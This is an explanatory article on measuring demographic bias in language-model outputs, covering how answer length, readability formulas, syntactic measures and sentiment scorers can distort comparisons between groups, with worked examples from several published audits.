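In August 2026, Van Koevering and Field tested whether a user's writing style affects the length and complexity of the answer. They took 427 real requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. The first used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of a direct demand. The second used features associated with men, such as assertive verbs and few qualifiers. For example, a request for a visa cover letter began "Could you possibly help us out" in the first style and "Write a cover letter" in the second. GPT-4 and three open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families answered both versions.

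The abstract describes the answers to the women's style as "shorter, less sophisticated, and less formal". The evidence is weakest for "shorter". Van Koevering and Field ran paired t-tests for each model and type of document, comparing the two answers to the same request. Word count differed significantly in far fewer of these comparisons than readability did, so the results do not show the consistent gap in length that the abstract implies.

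A follow-up experiment added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, producing four versions of each request. The table shows the average number of words per answer.

| Document | Women's style, woman's name | Women's style, man's name | Men's style, woman's name | Men's style, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Job application | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
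| Resignation letter | 243 | 275 | 269 | 254 |

Style had no significant effect on word count for any of the three documents. Job applications averaged 284 words across the names in both styles. Readability differed significantly for emails and job applications, but by less than half a school grade. Job applications averaged grade 13.3 in the women's style and 13.7 in the men's. The follow-up used Mann–Whitney tests, which don't use the pairing and so can miss small differences that a paired test would detect. Its results on length are therefore weak evidence that no gap exists, but they don't support a general claim that the answers are shorter.

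Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were copying the style of the request by checking how well each property of the request predicted the same property of the answer. Longer requests got shorter answers, which is the opposite of copying. R², the share of the variation in the answers that the request's property accounts for, was at most 0.34, for the number of different words in job applications. For word count, it ranged from 0.07 in emails to 0.33 in resignation letters.

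A low R² does not rule out copying, because style may account for even less of the variation. If two equally large groups of answers differ by Cohen's *d* of 0.2, group membership explains only about 1% of the variance. A property of the request with an R² of 0.07 could then account for the whole gap. Van Koevering and Field provide stronger evidence against copying, since the effects they found persisted after they controlled for the complexity of the request and for style features carried over into the answer.

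A harder problem is that the women's-style requests sounded less natural. Three raters, who did not know which style they were reading, scored each request from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled a real one. The women's style averaged 3.35 and the men's 4.33. The models may have been responding partly to awkward phrasing that real women's requests might not contain.

The names had no significant effect on any measure for any document. That result is fairly informative for emails and job applications, but less so for resignation letters, which had only 27 requests. With the women's style, resignation letters were 32 words shorter for a woman's name than for a man's, but the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

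Names may have had a weak effect because Llama 3.2 3B represents their gender less distinctly than it represents writing style. Van Koevering and Field trained simple classifiers on the numbers that the model computes while processing a request. The classifiers identified the style with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. An audit that changed only the name would probably have missed the differences that came with style. But the style comparison cannot show how a model treats women who write directly or men who hedge, because its requests don't identify the writer.

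It is also uncertain how much readers would notice. GPT-4 compared pairs of its own answers and judged which author seemed more competent. It rated 67 of the 103 pairs a tie, and chose the men's-style answer in 25 and the women's-style answer in 11.

### How length leaks into other measures

A difference in length can create differences in measures that appear to describe something else. The best-known case is the type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) defines each different word as a type and each occurrence of it as a token, which is an older meaning of "token" from linguistics. The sentence "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types, so its ratio is 0.8.

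The ratio falls as a text grows, because common words such as "the" keep returning while new words become rarer. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the decline from Heaps' law, which relates the number of types *V* to the text length *L*:

*V* ∝ *L*^β, so *V*/*L* ∝ *L*^(β−1)

Because β is below 1, the ratio falls as a text gets longer. If β were 0.8, doubling a text's length would lower its ratio by 13%, even if the writer's vocabulary stayed the same. The law holds best for very long texts, but the ratio also tends to fall with length in short answers.

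In Van Koevering and Field's follow-up, emails in the women's style had a higher type-token ratio (0.64 to 0.66, against 0.62 to 0.63), which could suggest a richer vocabulary, but they were also about 11 words shorter on average. The job applications were equally long in both styles, and their ratios were nearly identical. Because shorter texts tend to have higher ratios, length probably explains part of the difference in emails, although the gap in length may be too small to explain all of it.

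Several methods reduce the problem. *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) calculates the ratio on random samples of a fixed length and averages the results. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) describes two alternatives. The moving-average ratio slides a window of fixed size through the text, for example words 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and averages the ratios. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of consecutive words it takes for the ratio to fall to a set level. A window has to fit inside the shortest text in the comparison, so very short answers need separate treatment here too.

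A longer answer has more room for hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", so auditors often report hedges per 100 words. In Van Koevering and Field's main experiment, emails written for the women's style averaged 1.52 hedges and those for the men's style averaged 1.01. Length cannot explain the women's-style excess, since those emails were, if anything, shorter. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues similarly argued that verbosity did not cause their differences in tone, because average lengths were stable at about 145 to 155 words. Length also affects the scores from some sentiment programs, including the widely used VADER.

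Dividing by length can also overcorrect. If the only hedge in each answer is a closing sentence advising the user to consult a professional, a 100-word answer has twice the hedging rate of a 200-word answer. Reporting the count beside the rate shows that both answers contain one hedge.

### Adjusting for length

A common next step is to fit a regression, which estimates the gap between groups while holding length constant:

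*score* = *a* + *b* · *group* + *c* · *length*

The coefficient *b* is the estimated difference in score between answers of equal length, which is not the same as the difference users experience. Suppose answers to women average 200 words with four hedges, and answers to men average 150 words with three. Women see one more hedge per answer, but the rate is the same, so the adjusted gap could be zero. If the identity label caused the longer answers, the adjustment has removed part of the label's effect.

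Statisticians call length a mediator here because it lies on the path from cause to outcome. The total effect is the full difference, including whatever comes through length, and the direct effect is the part that does not come through length. An auditor should report both, because the total effect describes what people receive and the direct effect, which is adjusted for length, helps explain it.

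Whether to remove the part of a difference that comes through length depends on the purpose. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had good reason to remove it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses the better of two models' answers, and it tends to favour longer ones. One version of GPT-4, compared against its own standard answers, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

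Dubois and colleagues modelled an answer's chance of winning using the model that wrote it, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation between the contest's ranking and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

They wanted to stop models from winning by being wordy, and they could check their adjustment against human votes. A bias auditor often has no such standard. Length may also be part of the harm, for example when one group gets three suggestions and another gets five. A score adjusted for length would then hide the difference the audit was meant to find.

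The adjustment also requires the two groups' answers to overlap in length. If all answers to one group have 100 to 150 words and all answers to the other have 200 to 250, the regression has to extrapolate to compare answers of equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to the AlpacaEval method, which does not check that each model has produced both long and short answers. It suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers where the overlap is missing. An auditor could do the same for each identity label, but the results would then describe answers written to a requested length.

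Even with good overlap, holding length constant can mislead. Suppose a model writes more when it discusses obstacles, and obstacles make an answer sound negative. If one group's answers are longer for another reason, such as extra politeness, then a long answer to that group is less likely to be about obstacles than an equally long answer to the other group. Comparing the two would show a sentiment gap that comes partly from matching on length. Randomly assigning the label does not prevent this, because the label can still affect the length.

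Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, show how easily a reader can mistake the role of length in a study. They had 56 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and recorded sentiment, type-token ratio and number of tokens. Only sentiment was an outcome. The other two entered the regressions as controls, which Hu and colleagues describe as "proxies for data generation quality":

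log-odds(*positive*) = α + β₁ · *"We" sentence* + β₂ · *type-token ratio* + β₃ · *tokens*

Pooled across models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Both figures come from a regression that controls for sentence length and type-token ratio, a measure of word variety. If "We are" also led to longer sentences, and longer sentences were more often positive, the 93% leaves out that part of the effect. The two controls also overlap, because the type-token ratio falls as sentences get longer. Fitting the same regression without them would show how much the controls change these estimates.

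Hu and colleagues also selected sentences before measuring sentiment. They capped the completions of their base models at 50 tokens and removed sentences that had fewer than five words or shared a run of five words with another sentence. For GPT-4, 84% of the "They are" sentences remained, but only 62% of the "We are" sentences did. Under a simpler prompt, chat models had tended to repeat cheerful lines such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." If the filter mostly removed such sentences, the raw output favoured "we" even more strongly than the published odds suggest.

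## How are sentence structure and readability measured?

Two answers with the same number of words can differ greatly in how hard they are to read, because one may use long, nested sentences. Auditors measure this difference either by analyzing the grammar of each sentence or by applying a readability formula, which uses only the lengths of sentences and words. Both methods depend on how a program splits the text into sentences, so formatting the same words as a bulleted list can shift a readability score by several school grades.

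### Five measures of one sentence

Compare these two short texts:

- "The nurse who treated the older man left early."
- "The nurse treated the older man. She left early."

The one-sentence version and the two-sentence version each have nine words and twelve syllables. Mean sentence length, the number of words divided by the number of sentences, is 9 for the first and 4.5 for the second.

A clause is a group of words built around a verb. The one-sentence version has a main clause, "The nurse left early", and a subordinate clause, "who treated the older man", which could not stand alone as a statement. That makes two clauses per sentence. Abeliuk and colleagues measure subordination as the share of clauses that are subordinate, which is 50% here. The two-sentence version has one clause per sentence and no subordination.

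Measuring tree depth and dependency distance requires a parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In the example sentence, "older" depends on "man". One word, usually the main verb, depends on no other word and is the root of the tree. Here the root is "left". The numbers in brackets give each word's position in the sentence.

| Word | Depends on | Distance | Steps from "left" |
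|---|---|---|---|
| The (1) | nurse (2) | 1 | 2 |
| nurse (2) | left (8) | 6 | 1 |
| who (3) | treated (4) | 1 | 3 |
| treated (4) | nurse (2) | 2 | 2 |
| the (5) | man (7) | 2 | 4 |
| older (6) | man (7) | 1 | 4 |
| man (7) | treated (4) | 3 | 3 |
| left (8) | – | – | 0 |
| early (9) | left (8) | 1 | 1 |

The eight distances add up to 17, so the mean dependency distance is 17/8, or about 2.1. Tree depth is the largest number in the last column, 4. The link from "nurse" to "left" contributes 6 of the 17 because the subordinate clause separates the subject from its verb. A reader has to keep "nurse" in mind until reaching "left", and linguists commonly assume that such long links strain working memory.

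The two-sentence version has seven links with a total distance of 10, which gives a mean of 1.4. Its maximum depth is 2.

| Measure | One sentence | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 9 | 4.5 |
| Clauses per sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Subordinate clauses | 50% | 0% |
| Mean dependency distance | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Maximum tree depth | 4 | 2 |

Dependency distance is the most common basis for measuring syntactic complexity in research on AI text, according to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies. There is some evidence that it does reflect complexity. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared German sentences with simplified versions and found that the simplified ones had lower average tree depth and average dependency distance. The share of links longer than three words,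 which is also based on dependency distance, did not fall consistently and correlated only weakly with tree depth. An auditor who reports one syntactic measure therefore cannot assume that others would give the same result.

### The counting rules differ between studies

Published values of "average dependency length" may not be comparable, because researchers count different links. The table shows the average for each of the two texts about the nurse under four counting rules.

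| Counting rule | One sentence | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Count links between words only | 17/8 = 2.1 | 10/7 = 1.4 |
| Count full stops as well | 19/9 = 2.1 | 16/9 = 1.8 |
| Count words and an artificial root | 25/9 = 2.8 | 15/9 = 1.7 |
| Add up the distances in each sentence, then average the sums | 17 | 5 |

Parsers usually treat a full stop as a separate item that depends on the main verb. Counting it cuts the gap between the two versions from 0.7 to 0.3, because the two-sentence version has an extra full stop and its other links are short. Wang and colleagues add an artificial root in front of the first word and count the link from there to the main verb. This also raises every tree depth by one, so the depths here would be 5 and 3. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu (2013) point out in *The risks of mixing dependency lengths from sequences of different length* that some linguists average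 the total distance per sentence, which makes long sentences look far more complex.

"Tree depth" is also ambiguous. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) uses the term for the depth of a constituency tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Such a tree can have many more levels than a dependency tree for the same sentence. An audit can use any of these rules if it applies the same one to every text, but a depth of 5 in one study may correspond to a depth of 4 in another.

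### Long sentences have deeper trees and longer links

A nine-word sentence cannot contain a link of 20 words, so dependency distance depends partly on sentence length. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu show how strong this dependence would be if word order were random. In a sentence of *n* words, the expected mean distance would be

(*n* + 1)/3

which is 3.3 for nine words and 8.3 for 24 words. Real sentences have shorter links than that and the average grows more slowly, but it does grow.

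*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) therefore compared sentences within bands of similar length. The researchers gave six models the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles from late 2023 and early 2024, and compared the continuations with the newspaper's own opening paragraphs. These are the mean dependency distances for the newspaper and for one of the models, Mistral 7B.

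| Words in the sentence | *New York Times* | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 11–20 | 3.19 | 3.12 |
| 21–30 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 31–40 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| 41 or more | 4.01 | 3.95 |

The newspaper also had a higher share of sentences over 30 words, at 31% compared with Mistral's 17%. Averaging the five figures, weighted by the number of sentences in each band, gives 3.38 for the newspaper and 3.23 for Mistral, a gap of 0.15. If Mistral had produced the newspaper's mix of sentence lengths, its average would have been 3.31 and the gap 0.07. Sentence length therefore accounted for about half of the overall difference in dependency distance.

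Likewise, if a model's answers to one group have longer sentences, their trees will probably be deeper and their links longer, even if the model builds sentences of any given length the same way for everyone. An auditor who reports the gaps in sentence length, tree depth and link length as separate findings may be counting one difference three times. Overall averages can even mislead about which group has the longer links. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu note that one language can have a longer average distance than another overall but a shorter one at particular sentence lengths.

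Sentence-length bands have to be wide enough to contain a reasonable number of sentences. *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances* (2022) reports that very short and very long sentences are scarce, with some lengths occurring only once in its data. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu also suggest leaving out sentences of fewer than three words, since the words in a two-word sentence are always one position apart.

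Banding has the same drawback as adjusting for answer length, so a careful audit reports the gap both with and without it.

Even sentences of equal length can have trees of different shapes, which limit how short their links can be. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues dealt with this by computing a score for each sentence from its total dependency distance, *D*:

Ω = (*D*ʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ − *D*) / (*D*ʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ − *D*ᵐⁱⁿ)

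Here *D*ʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ is the total expected if the same tree's words came in random order, and *D*ᵐⁱⁿ is the smallest total that any order allows. The best possible order scores 1, and random orders average 0. The newspaper's sentences scored higher than every model's, meaning their word order was more efficient, although their links were longer than most models'. The shapes of the trees made the links longer, so a greater dependency distance does not prove that the writing is clumsier.

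### Class and sentence structure in Chilean career advice

In June 2026, Abeliuk and colleagues used these measures to test whether models write differently for users of different social classes. Their larger experiment used 118 name profiles that varied by class and gender. The high-status first names were Agustín for men and Agustina for women, and the low-status ones were Byron and Nayareth. They paired each high-status first name with 30 high-status surnames and each low-status first name with 29 low-status surnames. Each prompt gave the user's name and then made a request from one of nine domains, such as art, health, law and travel. GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B each answered at temperature zero.

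Most of the differences were small and not significant. The clearest pattern was in employment questions, where users asked how to get promoted, do well in an interview or write a CV. GPT-4o mini's answers to high-status names had deeper trees than its answers to low-status names (Cohen's *d* = 0.33). The effect was 0.69 among men and not significant among women. If depths follow a bell curve, a random answer to a high-status name has a deeper tree than a random answer to a low-status one 59% of the time when *d* is 0.33, and 69% of the time when it is 0.69.

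Copying the user's style cannot explain this gap, because every user made the same requests in the same words. Such copying may be weak anyway. In a large public collection of chats, Wang and colleagues found that users and models did not converge significantly on any single syntactic measure as conversations went on.

It is less clear what the deeper trees mean. Abeliuk and colleagues interpret them as more elaborate advice for high-status users, but not as systematic simplification for low-status ones. They did not compare sentences of similar length, so the trees may be deeper partly because the sentences were longer. The value of *d* is also not a measure of how many levels deeper the trees were, because it divides that difference by the spread of the scores. Here, the spread reflects differences both between names and between three rather different requests.

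The study used only one first name for each combination of class and gender, so the effect of class on the result for men can't be separated from the effect of the particular names Agustín and Byron. The surnames also carry ethnic associations. Most of the low-status ones are of Mapuche (an Indigenous people) or Eastern European origin, while the high-status ones are Arab, Sephardic Jewish or typical of the old Chilean elite. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this mixture because real names work the same way, and say that the effects should be read as responses to a name's combined associations. Repeating the study with several first names per group would show whether the result for men depends on this one pair.

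The other models did not reproduce the pattern. Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone, but its answers to high-status names had a longer dependency distance (*d* = 0.29). This is consistent with GPT-4o mini's deeper trees, though the measure is different. GPT-4o mini's career advice was more positive for high-status names (*d* = 0.48), but Qwen-2.5-7B's was more positive for low-status names (*d* = 0.37), so auditing each model alone would have led to opposite conclusions about which class gets more positive advice.

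Abeliuk and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when testing individual words, but not across domains, models and measures, so they ask readers to treat the prominence of employment as a description of their data. Seven measures of length, vocabulary and syntax in nine domains and three models make 189 comparisons between the classes. About nine of these would have p-values below 0.05 even if the names had no effect.

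### The Flesch formulas

Readability formulas do without a parser. The two best-known ones use the same two quantities, the average number of words per sentence and the average number of syllables per word:

ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch reading ease score is higher for easier texts. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and very difficult texts can score below zero. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level expresses difficulty as a US school grade, so it is higher for harder texts.

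Each text about the nurse has nine words and 12 syllables, or 1.33 syllables per word. The one-sentence version has an ease score of 84.9 and a grade of 3.7, while the two-sentence version has an ease score of 89.5 and a grade of 1.9. The scores differ only because of the extra full stop.

Because the formulas weight their inputs differently, they can rank two texts in opposite orders of difficulty. Suppose one group's answers average 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, and another's average 20 words and 1.5 syllables. The second group's answers are harder by the grade formula (9.9 against 9.1) but easier by the ease formula (59.6 against 56.3). An auditor who computed both scores could make either group appear disadvantaged by reporting only one.

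The grade formula comes from a US Navy study, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), which tested 531 Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. The researchers removed every fifth word and asked the readers to fill the gaps. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the readers filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The formula is a regression that predicts these grades from sentence length and word length.

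This origin limits what the formula can show about a chatbot. The passages were continuous prose with grades from 5.5 to 16.3, so a grade of 24 lies far outside the data. The formula also ignores word order and meaning, so shuffling a sentence's words would not change its grade. Kincaid and colleagues warned that repeated technical words probably inflate the computed difficulty. A mechanic finds the tenth mention of "carburettor" no harder than the first, but the formula counts all four syllables every time. The same applies to an identity label that a model keeps repeating, such as "man with schizophrenia".

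### Medical advice at grade 24

The largest readability gaps in this literature come from health advice. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) reported on 42,000 answers by Llama-3-8B to medical questions. The study used 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. Llama first wrote 500 questions for each profile from a prompt that did not identify the patient, then answered them with a short description of the patient at the start of the prompt. Because the questions differed between profiles, the answers are not counterfactual pairs. But with 14,000 answers for each sex, chance differences between the questions should largely average out.

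Answers to intersex patients were longer and, by both formulas, harder to read. Since the two formulas share their two inputs, anyone who has both scores can work backwards to the inputs:

words per sentence = [84.6 × (grade + 15.59) − 11.8 × (206.835 − ease)] / 21.017

syllables per word = [0.39 × (206.835 − ease) − 1.015 × (grade + 15.59)] / 21.017

This also works for group averages if the software applied the standard formulas to the same counts. In the table, the ease scores and grades come from Kondrup and Imouza, and the last two columns come from solving the equations.

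| Patient | Ease | Grade | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5.87 | 22.52 | 40.6 | 1.89 |
| Female | 4.82 | 22.68 | 40.6 | 1.90 |
| Intersex | −3.53 | 24.64 | 43.8 | 1.96 |

The intersex answers thus had about three more words per sentence than the male answers, and slightly longer words. Sentence length accounts for 1.27 of the 2.12-grade difference, and word length for the other 0.85. Word length accounts for most of the difference in the ease score, 6.1 of the 9.4 points.

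A mean of more than 40 words per sentence is suspiciously high. Korpan's GPT-4o texts averaged 17 to 19, and Ju and colleagues found an average of 26.5 in news articles by Llama-3.1-8B, a later model of the same size. Chatbots often answer medical questions with lists, whose items may not end in a full stop. If the software ended sentences only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, it would have counted each such list as one long sentence. Kondrup and Imouza do not say how they split the sentences, and they did not test this explanation.

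If this explanation is correct, part of the readability gap may reflect the gap in length, because an extra list item lengthens both the answer and the "sentence" that the list is counted as. The ethnic comparisons fit this explanation. Answers to American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Black patients were the longest in every medical category, and the two Indigenous groups also had the lowest reading-ease scores.

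Repeated labels might explain the longer words, though the study did not test this either. "Intersex" has two more syllables than "male". The gap in word length is about seven syllables per 100 words, so the label would account for all of it only if it appeared three or four times in every 100 words. Few doctors would mention a patient's sex that often, so the label is probably a partial explanation at best. Long medical terms, such as "endocrinologist", could account for the rest. The evidence from the ethnic groups is mixed. "American Indian or Alaska Native" is a long label, and those patients got the answers that were hardest to read, but "White or European American" is also long, and the answers to White patients were among the easiest.

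Kondrup and Imouza also report that the largest gaps roughly doubled when they combined sex with ethnicity. This does not show that being both intersex and Indigenous has an effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects. If the effects simply add up, the gap between an intersex Indigenous patient and a male White one will be larger than the gap for either attribute alone. Combining the attributes also raises the number of pairs of groups from 21 to 210, and the largest of 210 gaps will tend to exceed the largest of 21.

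The study shows a consistent difference in the output of one small model, though its successors may not share it. To establish that patients would find the advice harder to read, someone would have to split the lists, mask the labels and rescore the same 42,000 answers.

### One list, three scores

The effect of splitting a list is easy to demonstrate. Here is an invented answer in the style of a chatbot:

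You can ease a mild headache at home by drinking a large glass of water, resting in a dark, quiet room, taking ibuprofen with food, and avoiding bright screens until bedtime. You should see a doctor if the pain gets worse.

It has 42 words and 52 syllables. A program that splits text only at full stops counts two sentences, the second of which runs from "Try these steps" to "gets worse" and has 34 words. A program that also splits at line breaks counts seven.

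| Treatment of the list | Sentences | Words per sentence | Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 2 | 21 | 80.8 | 7.2 |
| Split at line breaks | 7 | 6 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Removed, with "Try these steps" | 2 | 8 | 103.5 | 0.8 |

Splitting the list into separate sentences changes its readability grade by almost six, nearly three times the gap between intersex and male patients in *Dr. Bias*. A model could produce the same difference between two groups by putting full stops after list items for one group but not the other.

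The formula was calibrated on prose, so none of the three grades is the true one. Splitting at line breaks is the most sensible default, because readers treat list items as separate units. An auditor should also report what share of each group's text is in lists. If the shares differ, the finding is about formatting, and comparing the prose alone will show whether anything else differs.

### What cleaning and parsing can do to a comparison

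Lists can also distort syntactic measures, because a parser will build a tree even for a 34-word string of joined list items. Ju and colleagues therefore cleaned their texts before analysing the syntax. They had models continue Wikipedia and news articles and answer questions from an online forum, then dropped every sentence with fewer than three words, more than 500 words, or no verb. They found the same trends when they repeated their main comparisons without these filters.

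Cleaning the text can also introduce errors. Ju and colleagues found that removing sentences distorted the readability scores, so they calculated the scores from the original texts, using only articles of more than 100 words. In a bias audit, a filter that deletes text without a verb would keep the list item "Bring a pen" and delete "A new pen". If a model writes noun lists for one group and instructions for another, the filter would remove much more of the first group's advice.

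Excluding texts after parsing also needs care, because longer texts are more likely to be dropped. Ju and colleagues left an article out of their article-level results if a parser failed on any of its sentences. Such failures were rare in their study, but if a parser fails on 1% of sentences, this rule will keep 90% of ten-sentence answers and only 74% of thirty-sentence answers. If one group gets longer answers, the audit would lose more of that group's data, and the lost answers would be disproportionately its longer ones. Audits should therefore report the number of exclusions for each group.

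Parsers can also run without error but return a wrong analysis. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues chose English news partly because parsers are very accurate on it. Parsers may be less accurate on other languages, or on the sentence fragments and headings in a chatbot's answer. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but an identity label can cause mistakes for only one group.

In "The nurse treated the man with dementia," the words "with dementia" describe the man, but a parser could attach them to "treated", as if dementia were the treatment. The correct tree has a depth of 3 and a mean dependency distance of 1.3. The incorrect one has a depth of 2 and a mean distance of 1.7, so the mistake makes the sentence look simpler on one measure and more complex on the other. "The nurse treated the older man" does not have this ambiguity. If an audit compares the labels "man with dementia" and "older man", part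 of the syntactic gap could therefore come from the parser. Checking a sample of parsed sentences by hand for each label would reveal the problem, and replacing both labels with "man" before parsing would prevent it.

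## How is sentiment scored, and can the scores be trusted across groups?

Auditors use sentiment scores to compare how positive a model's texts sound for different groups, but the identity label alone may change the score. Several popular scoring programs give a sentence a lower score when it mentions a deaf or autistic person, even if nothing else in it changes. Auditors therefore have to check the scoring program for this bias before using it to test a model.

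### Word lists and trained classifiers

VADER, a free program from 2014, looks up each word in a list that people have rated from −4 to +4, and words that are not on the list count as zero. It adjusts some values for context, so that "not great" counts as negative, and adds them up. It then converts the sum *s* into a score between −1 and +1:

score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

| Sum of word values | Score |
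|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

Doubling the sum from 2 to 4 raises the score by 0.26, but doubling it from 10 to 20 raises it by only 0.05. Chatbots' answers are often long and polite, so their sums are high and their scores cluster near 1. One answer can contain twice as much praise as another and score almost the same.

Length can also create a gap in scores between texts with the same tone. A 50-word answer with a sum of 4 and a 250-word answer with a sum of 20 have the same density of positive words, but they score 0.72 and 0.98. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results reduces both problems. TextBlob, another free program, averages the values of the words it recognises, so length alone does not raise its scores.

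The other kind of scorer is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. If it has only two categories, positive and negative, it computes a raw number for each and converts the difference *d* into a probability:

*P*(positive) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

A difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, and a difference of 6 gives 0.998. The probability measures how confident the classifier is, not how positive the text is. A mildly pleasant sentence can score 0.99 because it is clearly not negative.

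Neutral text is harder to score, because a two-way classifier has no category for it. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee and colleagues used a popular two-way classifier, a version of DistilBERT, and noticed that it rated some neutral sentences as highly negative. A small change in wording can move such a sentence's score from one extreme to the other. Classifiers with a neutral category avoid this problem, but a single score computed from their output can still be ambiguous. If the score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", a sentence scores 0 when the classifier is certain it is neutral, but also when the classifier gives it a 50% chance of being positive and a 50% chance of being negative.

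### Sentiment and regard

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), whose study did most to shape this kind of audit, questioned whether sentiment was the right thing to measure. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, they had GPT-2 and an older Google model complete ten openings, five about occupation and five about respect, such as "The gay person was known for". Each opening mentioned a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person.

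One of GPT-2's completions of "The Black man worked as" was "a pimp for 15 years". Two common sentiment programs scored that sentence as neutral when the person's identity was replaced by "XYZ", because it contains no emotional words. Sheng and colleagues therefore proposed measuring regard, which can differ from sentiment. Regard is how favourably a text presents a particular group or person.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
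|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |

Three people labelled each of 360 completions for sentiment and regard, without seeing which group the completion was about. For the 302 completions with a usable majority label, the rank correlation between sentiment and regard was 0.95 in the respect texts but only 0.70 in the occupation texts. VADER's scores correlated less well with the human regard labels, at 0.69 in the respect texts and 0.54 in the occupation texts. Even these correlations may be too high, because the researchers had used VADER to pick equal numbers of positive and negative completions, leaving out the neutral ones, which are harder to rank.

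Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict regard and applied it to 500 completions for each combination of group and opening type (respect or occupation). With both types, GPT-2's texts showed more negative regard for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people. The respect texts showed more negative regard for men than for women, but the occupation texts, where the word "prostitute" was frequent, showed the reverse. The gaps in negative regard were larger than those in negative sentiment, so an audit of sentiment alone would have underestimated them.

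The classifier was trained on only 212 sentences and tested on 30. Its accuracy was just under 80%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because the test set was so small.

### BOLD and the first large audits

Sheng and colleagues wrote their openings by hand. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took the 23,679 openings in *BOLD* from Wikipedia to get more natural prompts. The openings covered professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology, and the researchers used them to test GPT-2, BERT and three settings of a model called CTRL. They replaced each person's name with "Person" before scoring so that names wouldn't affect the scores. They scored the texts with VADER, counting 0.5 or above as positive and −0.5 or below as negative.

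About 77% of the texts in the gender domain were neutral by this rule. Texts about actresses were negative significantly less often than texts about actors (4.7% against 6.9%). They were also positive slightly more often (17.8% against 17.0%), but that difference was not significant. For race, 8.2% of texts about African Americans were negative, compared with 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

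The pooled sentiment scores favoured actresses, but the texts from at least one model, GPT-2, showed negative regard for a larger share of actresses (33%) than of actors (28%). The racial gaps in regard were tiny. Negative regard was more common for African Americans than for European Americans by less than one percentage point in every model and by 1.3 points in Wikipedia's sentences. The models were therefore no more biased than the human text on this measure.

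In the BOLD study, Dhamala and colleagues also asked people to label 1,960 of the gender texts, and VADER's labels matched theirs 81% of the time. But most of the texts were neutral, and neutral texts are easier to label. People agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels. The 2.2-point gap between actors and actresses depends on those negative labels, so it could be real only if the errors were spread fairly evenly between the two groups.

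The share of texts counted as positive also depends on the cutoff. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) describes VADER scores above 0.05 as positive, while BOLD uses a cutoff of 0.5. A text whose only scored word is worth 2 points gets 0.46, so it is positive under the lower cutoff but neutral under BOLD's. Nearly all long chatbot answers may be positive under both cutoffs, which would make the share of positive texts uninformative.

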